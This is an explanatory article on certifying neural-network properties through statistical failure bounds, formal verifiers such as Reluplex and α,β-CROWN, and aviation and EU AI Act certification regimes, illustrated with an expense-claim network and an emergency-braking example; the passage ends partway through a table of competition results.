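# Certifying AI properties with statistical verification and neuro-symbolic design

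## What it means to certify a property of an AI system

Certification is a decision by an authority or assessor to accept a system for use, based on evidence about its behaviour. Makers of avionics and medical devices have long worked under certification regimes. These regimes are poorly suited to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody wrote down the steps that lead from inputs to outputs. Some researchers therefore try to put a statistical bound on how often an opaque system fails. Others build systems that decide by explicit rules, which an assessor can read.

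Suppose a company uses a neural network to approve or refuse expense claims from photographs of receipts. Company policy caps a single claim at 500 euros. An outside assessor has to decide whether the network may run without a clerk checking its decisions, and the vendor's only evidence is a statement that the network is "99 percent accurate". That figure is almost useless because the assessor cannot tell which receipts it covers, who judged the decisions, whether the vendor tested the version now on sale, or whether the errors were trivial or 5,000-euro mistakes.

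A usable *certificate* is a document that someone else can check. It states a property, a system version, an input domain, a guarantee and the assumptions behind the guarantee. The *property*, or specification, is a precise statement of what the outputs must satisfy for a stated set or distribution of inputs. Here it could be that the network refuses whenever the total on the receipt exceeds 500 euros, which we will call the cap property. The *input domain* is the set or distribution of inputs that the certificate covers, such as photographed euro receipts of the kind that staff submitted last year. A receipt in yen is outside this domain, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

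In formal verification, M ⊨ P means that the system M satisfies the property P. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes D, M ⊨ P for learned models, where D stands for the data, including unseen data. A learned model is only meant to work on inputs that resemble some real stream of data, so a claim about the model is incomplete unless it specifies that stream. Wing also warns of circularity, because the assumptions that go into D may be the same ones the developer made when building M, so someone has to check D independently.

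### Why reading the code no longer works

With conventional software, the assessor could check the cap property by reading the code and finding the line that compares the total with 500 and branches. The aviation standard DO-178C makes this kind of reading systematic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, at the standard's strictest level, every system requirement must be traceable to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly.

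The expense network has no such line. It has a great many numerical weights, and if it enforces the cap, it does so because clerks used to refuse over-limit receipts and training pushed the weights towards imitating those decisions. Wing compares a deep network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that inspection requires access to the artefact and the ability to interpret it, and that a neural network offers neither. Access is partly a commercial matter, and a regulator could demand it. Interpretation is harder, because an assessor who has every weight still cannot trace them to a requirement.

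The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), also warns that requirements may not flow down into a learned system as they do into conventional designs, and that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from its data and learning process. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), conventional assurance has worked for machine learning only in select applications, such as a classifier for runway signs, and only up to the middle of aviation's five assurance levels.

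The first difficulty, even before the code, is stating the requirement. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine of his computed the factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls this functional correctness and considers it unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. People train networks for such tasks because they lack such a definition. The requirement "approve exactly the claims that deserve approval" has no mathematical definition either.

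Single properties can still be certified, and Albarghouthi's main examples apply to the receipts. Robustness would mean that a slightly darker photograph does not change the decision. The cap property is an example of what he calls safety, the avoidance of a bad state. Consistency could require that a network that approves a 400-euro dinner also approve the same dinner at 300 euros. These properties would not guarantee that the network judges expenses correctly, since a network that refuses every claim also has the cap property.

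### A score, a proof and a bound

Suppose the assessor draws 3,000 over-limit receipts at random from the input domain and runs them through the network, which refuses them all. The assessor could then make three different claims about the cap property, but the runs support only two of them.

| Evidence | The claim | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The network refused 100% of the 3,000 over-limit receipts tried | An honest record and correct judging |
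| Statistical guarantee | At 95% confidence, the network approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 over-limit receipts from the stated distribution | The same, plus independent random draws from that distribution |
| Deterministic guarantee | The network refuses every over-limit receipt in a stated set | A mathematical definition of the set and a valid proof |

The test score measures performance on past receipts, and applying it to next month's receipts requires a separate argument. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests, at rates of 5 to 20 percent, after minor changes in the prompt's syntax. They take this as proof that benchmark scores can certify unsafe systems. That is a fair point, but the problem applies to any badly chosen inputs. A statistical bound over receipts of a single layout would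 have the same weakness as a benchmark of such receipts.

The statistical guarantee adds a short calculation to the score. If the network's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of 3,000 draws in a row without a failure would be at most 0.999 to the power 3,000, which is just under 5 percent. An assessor who claims a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only after such a run therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of making that claim about a network whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher.

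That guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The *acceptable failure rate*, p* (Levy and Perl write δ), is the highest probability of failure on a receipt that the certifier will accept. The *confidence level*, 1 − α, is the probability, over repeated sampling, that the procedure gives a bound that holds. With p* = 0.001 and 1 − α = 0.95, the network passes if the upper bound on its failure rate, computed at 95 percent confidence, is no higher than 0.001. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent increases the number of clean receipts the test requires from about 3,000 to about 4,600, but does not change the network's actual failure rate.

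The score and the bound also depend on a *grader*, the program, model or person that decides whether an output satisfies the property. In the receipt example, the grader needs the correct amount, 740 euros. If the grader misreads the same receipts as the network does, both the score and the bound will make the network look better than it is.

A proof needs the inputs as a mathematical set, and "all photographs of receipts over 500 euros" is not one that anybody can write as a formula over pixels. What a verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can take is usually narrower. Start from one photograph of a 740-euro receipt and let C be the set of all images in which each pixel differs from that photograph by at most some small amount. The network f gives a score for "refuse" and a score for "approve"; let s be the first minus the second. In the form that *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses,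 the task is to show that

$$s(f(x)) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in C.$$

Testing cannot check every image in C. If the photograph is 100 by 100 pixels in greyscale and each pixel may move up to two steps either way, C can hold 5 to the power 10,000 images, a number with almost 7,000 digits. A verifier analyses the whole of C at once and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A proof is the strongest possible evidence for that one receipt and its near copies, but it gives no assurance about other receipts.

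How far to trust such a proof depends on the verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covers only sound methods, several of them incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Certification should still require it, because a false "proved" lets a bad system through, while an "unknown" only denies the vendor a certificate. The field's annual competition scores tools accordingly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules under which a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of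 proof on the tool that reports a violation, because it can produce a counterexample for them to run.

A verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound in practice. *SoundnessBench* exists because bugs can make a verifier unsound even when its underlying theory is right. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the gap between the full-precision model a verifier analyzes and the deployed model, which is slightly different numerically. An adversary can exploit this discrepancy to mislead every sound verifier known to the paper's authors. The certified version therefore has to match the deployed version, down to its arithmetic.

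In arms-control debates, "verification" instead means that another party checks a developer's claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the word in this sense for claims about training runs, safety tests and computing power.

### Low averages and inputs that always fail

The statistical guarantee can hold even if the network fails on every receipt of a particular kind. Suppose one supplier prints its totals with a wide gap after the thousands, so that 1 200 euros looks like a stray 1 followed by 200, and the network approves all of these receipts. If they make up 1 in 2,000 of the over-limit receipts and the network wrongly approves no others, the failure rate is 0.05 percent, half of what p* = 0.001 allows.

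Sampling does not reliably expose this. A random draw of 3,000 receipts has about a 22 percent chance of containing none from the supplier. If one turns up, the assessor records a failure and needs a larger sample to bring the bound below p*. A large enough sample will very probably do that, and the network should then pass under the terms of the certificate.

An accounts department may tolerate that failure rate, which lets through about 20 of 40,000 over-limit receipts. But if an employee notices what kind of receipt gets through and submits only that kind, the failure rate on that employee's claims is 100 percent, even though the network has not changed. The certificate is still true of last year's distribution, but that distribution no longer describes the inputs. Levy and Perl acknowledge this limit and restrict their method to faults that arise at random, which excludes deliberate attacks.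 Wing gives examples of what this leaves out. Graffiti on a stop sign led one classifier to miss the sign, and added noise led another to call a benign skin lesion malignant. Such inputs may be very rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them on purpose.

A proof can also establish that a property holds for most inputs rather than all of them. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a property by an input set, an output set and a proportion. The network satisfies the property if at least that proportion of the input set, measured by volume, leads to an output in the output set. A sound verifier can prove this with no sampling and no α. But even if the proportion is 99.9 percent, every image in some small region of the input set may still fail. Volume also weights all images in the set equally, whereas some images are more likely than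 others in a real stream of receipts. An assessor therefore has to check both how certain a guarantee is and whether it covers every input or only most of them.

### Bounding an opaque model or building a readable one

Levy and Perl argue for leaving the network opaque and bounding its behaviour. Their method does not require access to the weights or depend on the architecture, and a second assessor can repeat the sampling to confirm or refute the certificate. They regard p* as a value judgement that an authority should make in public, and compare it to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. Their certificate does not cover fairness or explainability, so it cannot tell an employee why the network refused a claim.

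In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that safety requires a guarantee that catastrophic states are unreachable whatever the distribution of inputs, not just a tolerable failure rate. No bound from sampling can provide that guarantee. They are also wary of tools that explain a decision afterwards by fitting a simpler model to it, since the simpler model may not match what the network computed. They prefer systems that are *transparent by design*, meaning that people can read the decision steps because those steps are the computation itself. Their candidates are *neuro-symbolic systems*, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

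In the talk *Promises, Promises*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Scherlis (2025) likewise lists auditability among the merits of symbolic and hybrid AI, and opacity and statistical error among the reasons to distrust current AI. Industry shows some sign of moving the same way. EASA notes in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that aviation's safety standards push certain applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, although most of the proposals it receives still rely on learning.

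The expense system is easy to rebuild this way. A network reads the total from the photograph and writes it into a field, and a rule refuses the claim if the field exceeds 500. The assessor can now prove that the cap holds for every number the field can contain, and a refused employee gets a reason. But the proof doesn't cover whether the network reads the receipt correctly. If a receipt comes from the supplier with the odd spacing, the network may misread a total above 500 as 200. The rule would then approve the claim, and the log would contain valid reasoning from a wrong number. The link between a symbol in the rules and the thing in the input it is meant to represent is called *symbol grounding*, and here it still depends on a neural network.

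The readable design narrows the disagreement a good deal by confining the doubt to the receipt reader, a smaller component with a simpler job. Misread totals are much easier to identify than wrongly approved claims. The assessor has to measure whether the smaller component also fails less often than the larger one would. To certify the cap for the whole system, from photograph to decision, the assessor still needs an acceptable failure rate for the receipt reader and a sample of receipts to test it on.

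## Stating the property, the input domain and the acceptable failure rate

Before anyone can test the receipt reader, somebody has to decide how often it may fail and on which receipts. Aviation has a well-known limit on the rate of its most dangerous failures, but the emerging rules for AI mostly don't specify an acceptable rate.

### What aviation asks for

Aircraft makers start from the function and work down to the code. Under ARP 4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers assess how bad each function's failure would be. The worse the consequences, the lower the failure probability they may accept. For a critical function such as flight control, Levy and Perl give the limit as 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

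Nobody tests software against that figure. The safety analysis assigns each piece of software an assurance level, from A (its failure could be catastrophic) down to E (no effect on safety). DO-178C sets out how much checking the developer must do at each level, but it doesn't specify a failure rate for the code. The idea is that few mistakes will survive if engineers trace every requirement and test the code thoroughly. The figure therefore applies to the aircraft function, while approval of the software depends on how carefully it was developed and checked.

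This arrangement does not fully work for learned systems because some of the checks become meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage.

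EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. One objective is to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how far performance may fall on inputs the model has not seen. The applicant still chooses the performance measures. In a summary of its approach written for a conference in September 2026, EASA asks for evidence that the system works "within its declared operational domain" but names no failure rate.

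According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also initially bar learned components from levels A and B. At other levels, it will accept only models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Applicants therefore cannot yet use machine learning in the functions for which aviation set its 10⁻⁹ limit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. Its first test case was a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network's input domain, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA in writing on what would count as compliance. The FAA also expects applicants to write requirements for the finished model, including its expected error, a statistical level of confidence and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. These are the components of a statistical guarantee, but the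 applicant has to supply the values.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, is drafting a common standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to level C and below and to models that do not change after training. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development, and its working group page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves.

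### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act is much broader than aviation law. It covers "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement, whose providers must pass a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. Article 9 requires a risk management process, which must determine what remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Levy and Perl point out that neither article sets a failure rate or specifies the form of evidence required. The Act's well-known figure of 10²⁵ floating-point operations measures the computation used to train a general-purpose model, not how often the model fails.

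A single failure rate for every high-risk system would make little sense, since a bad hiring recommendation and a wrongful arrest are different harms. But nobody sets a rate for each kind of system either. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who finds that providers largely certify themselves. If the expense system fell under such rules, its vendor could set the acceptable rate at one wrong approval in 20 and pass its own test against that rate.

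Providers also have more time than the original Act gave them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In aviation, EASA is working out what those duties mean in practice. Its proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, respond to the chapter of the Act that contains Articles 9 and 15. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (AVweb, September 2026) reported that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also proposed extending its guidance to symbolic AI, so systems that decide by explicit rules should eventually have their own route to approval.

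General technical standards don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, and its second part, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for assessing robustness with formal methods, but someone still has to decide how much robustness is enough. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise asks organisations to define their own risk tolerances in its risk management framework.

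### An authority decides, then a test gives pass or fail

Levy and Perl propose splitting certification into two stages. In Stage One, a competent authority sets the acceptable failure rate, p*, and the input domain, and publishes both. In Stage Two, the developer samples the system's behaviour and uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than p*.

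The acceptable failure rate, p*, should be set before testing, because a vendor who tests first and gets a bound of 0.004 will be tempted to declare 0.005 acceptable. Levy and Perl compare p* to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. Engineers must fix the level before they design a system because it determines what evidence they will need.

Levy and Perl write that a re-test against the published parameters "either confirms or defeats the original certificate", which is a bit too strong. The expense network that fails only on one supplier's receipts has a failure rate well below p* = 0.001, yet it would usually fail a re-test on 3,000 fresh receipts. A failed re-test therefore defeats the certificate only if it shows that the failure rate is above p*.

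### A risk budget for a braking system

Levy and Perl illustrate the two stages with autonomous emergency braking, in which a car detects a pedestrian and brakes without waiting for the driver. They take p* = 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation from aviation and treat it as a budget to divide among the conditions that might make the detector fail. Writing ε₁, ε₂ and so on for those conditions, the requirement is

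$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le p^*.$$

The exposure weight ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. Multiplying it by the probability of failure in that condition gives the condition's share of the total risk. Levy and Perl name three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They set the weight for noise at 1, because noise is always present, and give the other two weights only as high or low. The other numbers below are made up to show how a budget works.

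| Condition | Exposure weight | Allowed failure probability per hour in that condition | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ |

The detector is allowed to fail 500 times as often with a scratched lens as with ordinary noise, because scratched lenses are rare. Engineers can use a budget like this to decide where to focus their effort, without having to achieve near-perfection in conditions that hardly ever arise.

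It also makes the result depend heavily on the exposure weights. No test of the network can measure these, so the weight for scratched lenses has to come from counting them in the field. If drivers put off replacing scratched lenses, so that the true weight is 0.01, the scratched-lens share rises to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the total to 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, almost three times the limit, with no change to the network.

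Testing one disturbance at a time also misses failures that occur only when disturbances combine. If glare and scratches occur independently, both are present in 0.005 percent of the car's operating hours. Suppose the detector fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour under that combination. This alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to the failure rate, five times the whole budget.

The units don't match either. The budget is per hour, whereas Stage Two measures how often the network misreads a disturbed image, and Levy and Perl compare the two without converting. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one misread image counted as a failure, then to stay within the budget the network could misread at most about one image in 100 trillion. A car would presumably have to misread several images in a row before it missed a pedestrian, which would make the limit much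 looser. Whether sampling could confirm a rate as low as one in 100 trillion is a separate problem.

The paper calls the case a structured proof of concept. It reports no trained network, sample size or measured failure rate, so the case can't support the paper's claim to validate the method "under industrially realistic conditions". The paper acknowledges that full validation would need a real deployed system and an independently established threshold for comparison. The case does show what an authority would have to write down, most of which concerns the input domain.

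### Three ways to draw the domain

A certificate can be true but useless to the buyer if its author chose the wrong inputs. How this happens depends on the kind of input domain.

**Small changes around given inputs.** The assessor changes some example inputs slightly and checks that the decision stays the same. Levy and Perl use ε for this kind of neighbourhood, but they also call it the "operational input domain", which is very different. Suppose an assessor varies the brightness of 3,000 receipt photographs by up to 2 percent and the network's decisions almost never change. The certificate is true, but it does not cover the crumpled receipts that staff photograph on restaurant tables at night.

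The choice of starting inputs matters just as much. In the braking case, the developer draws only images that the network already classifies correctly, then disturbs them. The measured failure rate is therefore how often the network misses a pedestrian after the disturbance, given that it detected them before. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 50 in clear daylight, the sample excludes those misses, so the certificate could show a tiny failure rate for a car that is unsafe to drive.

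Developers may also be tempted to pick an input domain that suits the method. RoMA assumes that certain network scores follow a bell curve, and when they don't, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the domain until they do. For language models, whose scores often break this assumption when the test adds typing errors, they suggest swapping words for others of similar meaning instead. The assumption may then hold, but the certificate would not cover the typing errors that users will still make. Levy and Perl do say that the certificate should flag the regions it leaves out, and a buyer should read that part first.

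**An operational distribution.** The alternative is to describe the inputs the system will actually meet and how often it will meet them. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure rate of a network N this way:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \, O_p(x).$$

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, and O_p(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x occurs in use. The indicator is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs on which the network fails. Bensalem and colleagues note that this equals the probability that a system fails on a random demand, a measure already in IEC 61508.

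The profile alone can determine whether a network passes. Suppose the expense network wrongly approves 10 percent of handwritten over-limit receipts and 0.01 percent of printed ones. If 0.5 percent of over-limit receipts are handwritten, its failure rate is 0.06 percent, and it passes at p* = 0.001 (0.1 percent). If a new office abroad raises the handwritten share to 5 percent, the failure rate is 0.51 percent, about five times the limit, and the same network fails.

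A vendor can also lower the measured failure rate by widening the domain to include inputs on which the property cannot fail. The cap only matters for receipts above 500 euros. If those make up 1 in 2,000 of all receipts and the certificate covers all receipts, a network that approves everything breaks the cap on only 0.05 percent of them and passes. The IEC 61508 measure avoids this problem because it is defined per demand, and a demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. For the cap, only an over-limit receipt counts as a demand.

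The formula also assumes that each input has one correct answer. Bensalem and colleagues point out that people sometimes label the same image differently, which leaves an error that training can't remove. If 1 over-limit receipt in 200 is so smudged that its label is a coin toss, even a perfect reader will disagree with the label on about 1 in 400 and can't meet p* = 0.001. The authority would have to raise p*, leave smudged receipts out of the domain, or add a rule that sends them to a clerk, and only the rule deals with those receipts.

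Aviation engineers are still working out how to define such a domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts the usual practice for self-driving cars, which is to describe driving scenarios, with a data-based approach that describes the parameters defining the domain and the categories of data the system may meet in operation. EASA requires a domain definition, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, states that developers get no further guidance on how to produce one.

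Some properties barely need an input domain because they are rules over outputs. The expense cap, for example, can be written as a rule on the total field, so nobody has to predict which receipts will arrive. But the rule may not capture what its author cared about. An employee with a 900-euro dinner can submit two claims of 450 euros, and the system will obey the cap both times. The rule also depends on the network that supplies its inputs. For example, a proof that a car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian doesn't cover pedestrians the detector misses.

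Evaluators can catch many bad domains before running a long test by counting how many inputs in a fresh sample of real ones fall inside the domain as written. If a certificate guarantees a failure rate below 0.001 but covers only 90 percent of the receipts that arrive, the overall failure rate could still be about 10 percent, since nothing limits failures on the rest. This check requires a way to tell whether an input is inside the domain, and the deployed system needs one too. Levy and Perl want a monitor in the car that detects when conditions have left the certified domain and triggers a safe fallback manoeuvre, so the authority has to describe the domain in terms of conditions the monitor can detect.

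### Who sets p*

Critics can fairly object that choosing a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour is a political decision, even though the number looks like the result of an engineering calculation. Suppose 10 million cars carry the braking system and each drives 300 hours a year. The fleet would have about three failures a year at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and about 300 at 10⁻⁷. Engineers can't calculate which of these rates a society should accept, and pedestrians may disagree with the people selling the cars.

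Levy and Perl accept most of this. They reply that somebody makes the decision anyway, usually a developer who never states it, and that the two-stage framework requires it to be made publicly. Stage Two has no meaning until an authority has published p*, so nobody can certify a system until the political question has a public answer that others can dispute. Levy and Perl also insist that the developer must not answer it.

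That seems right, since a published limit is easier to dispute than one hidden in a training objective. But Levy and Perl leave open how the authority should reach its decision, and their own braking example isn't encouraging. It adopts the aviation figure, which came out of decades of expert argument about aircraft, without any deliberation about pedestrians or cars. They acknowledge that AI is moving into areas such as emergency medicine, where there is no accident record to argue from, and that no major jurisdiction has yet begun to set such failure rates.

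Publishing p* also does little good if the other choices stay private. Levy and Perl say that regulators and developers should define the domain together, but the developer will usually know far more about it. In the made-up budget above, misjudging how many lenses are scratched nearly tripled the risk without changing p*. An authority that wants the public to see what it has accepted would also have to publish the domain, the exposure weights and the evidence for both.

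The authority would also have to say whether the acceptable failure rate applies to all pedestrians on average or to each group separately. An average limit of 1 in 1,000 permits a detector that misses 1 in 20 wheelchair users, if wheelchair users make up 1 percent of the pedestrians it encounters and it misses few others. The authority could set a separate p* for each group, but each group would then need its own sample, and the smallest groups would be the hardest to sample.

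## Proving a property for every input in a region

Proving a property for every input in a region requires a region that can be defined as a mathematical set, but it doesn't require a sample. The method is easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand.

### A proof in two cases

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use *ReLUs*, or rectified linear units. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

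$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The property is y ≤ 1.5. It holds because the network computes the absolute value of x, but a verifier has only the weights to work from.

1. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the opposite of the property, y > 1.5. Any x that satisfies all of these is a counterexample. If no such x exists, the property holds.
2. It bounds each layer in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That is above 1.5, so the question is still open. The bound is loose because it lets both ReLUs reach 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.
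3. It splits the region at x = 0. If x is positive or zero, the second ReLU gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and y equals −x, which is again at most 1.
4. It stops, because both cases are now below 1.5 and together they cover the whole region.

If the property had been y ≤ 0.8, splitting could not have proved it, because the network outputs y = 0.9 at x = 0.9. The verifier could run the network at that input and report a counterexample.

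Real verifiers run the same loop on networks with many thousands of ReLUs. They differ mainly in how they compute the bounds and how long they can put off splitting.

### SMT solving and the aircraft proofs of 2017

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm solves quickly. Each ReLU, however, splits the problem into two cases, because its output equals its input if the input is positive and is 0 if the input is negative. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), these cases make the search grow exponentially. Two ReLUs give four combinations to check, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

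*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this splitting. It extends simplex so that a candidate solution can temporarily violate some ReLU constraints, then repairs the violations one at a time. In the small network above, it would start with every variable at 0, which violates y > 1.5. Setting the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 0.6 fixes that, but an output of 1 requires x = 1. The second ReLU then has an input of −1, so its output must drop to 0, and y falls back to 1. When repairs to a ReLU keep failing, the algorithm splits on that ReLU, and in this example simplex finds a contradiction in each case.

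In the experiments, many ReLUs never had to be handled, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the procedure as sound and complete. Completeness depends on being able to split ReLUs, since *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the algorithm may have to split some of them to guarantee that it finishes.

Katz and colleagues tried the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had only handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

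These proofs cover whole flight situations, much more than the neighbourhood of one photograph. This was possible because the networks take only five numbers as input, such as speeds and courses, so "the other aircraft is far away" is a simple condition on those numbers.

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test. Ladner and colleagues used them in the 2026 verification competition, with 186 pairs of a network and a property. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the competition, three tools settled all 186 pairs within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47, about a quarter.

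### Bounding with lines instead of intervals

The interval bound on the small network failed because it ignored the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind a family of verifiers called CROWN, keeps track of that. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

$$m z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1,$$

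where the verifier may choose any slope m in that range for the lower line. In the small network l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two x terms cancel, and the property follows without any splitting. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes the lines layer by layer until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box is easy to find.

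Lines can also be too loose. Consider y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) for the same range of x, with the property y ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5. Because the second ReLU has a minus sign, the upper bound on y uses its lower line, and the best available slope, m = 1/4, only proves y ≤ 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. On the left, y is 0. On the right, the first ReLU equals x, the best slope for the second is m = 1/2, and the bound tightens to exactly 0.5.

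Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. The strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after two refinements. The α stands for the slopes, which the verifier tunes to get the tightest bound, and is unrelated to the α in a confidence level. The β stands for a way to include the constraints from each split when computing the bounds.

Linear bound propagation alone is incomplete because it returns "unknown" whenever its bounds are too loose. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because there are finitely many ReLUs to split and each case that remains after splitting them all is a linear problem. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim that it is complete for ReLU networks. The argument does not apply to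 smooth functions such as softmax, because no finite number of splits makes them linear.

### What NP-completeness means in practice

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause has the form "A or not B or C", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy all the clauses together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check one clause:

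$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - A - (1-B) - C\big).$$

A ReLU can represent a 3-SAT clause by outputting 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network with one such ReLU per clause, plus a few to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, can indicate success only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks made this way, some with as many as 100 logical variables. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts, yet four of the tools solved all 100 networks. This does not contradict the theorem, because an individual problem in a hard class need not be hard. Random puzzles of this size are not especially hard for modern logic solvers either.

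NP-completeness means that no vendor of a verifier can credibly promise an answer for every network by a fixed date, so a certification plan has to cover the case where the answer is "unknown". A particular network may still be feasible to verify, and NP-completeness doesn't rule out fast incomplete methods or training a network so that it is easy to verify.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

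The 2026 competition had 13 tools. Its main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, and each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Every tool ran on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor (GPU).

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92 percent. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, each settled nearly 80 percent.

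Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of tiny networks, but leaving it out only lowers the winner's share to 91 percent. The differences between benchmarks matter more than this benchmark's effect on the total.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
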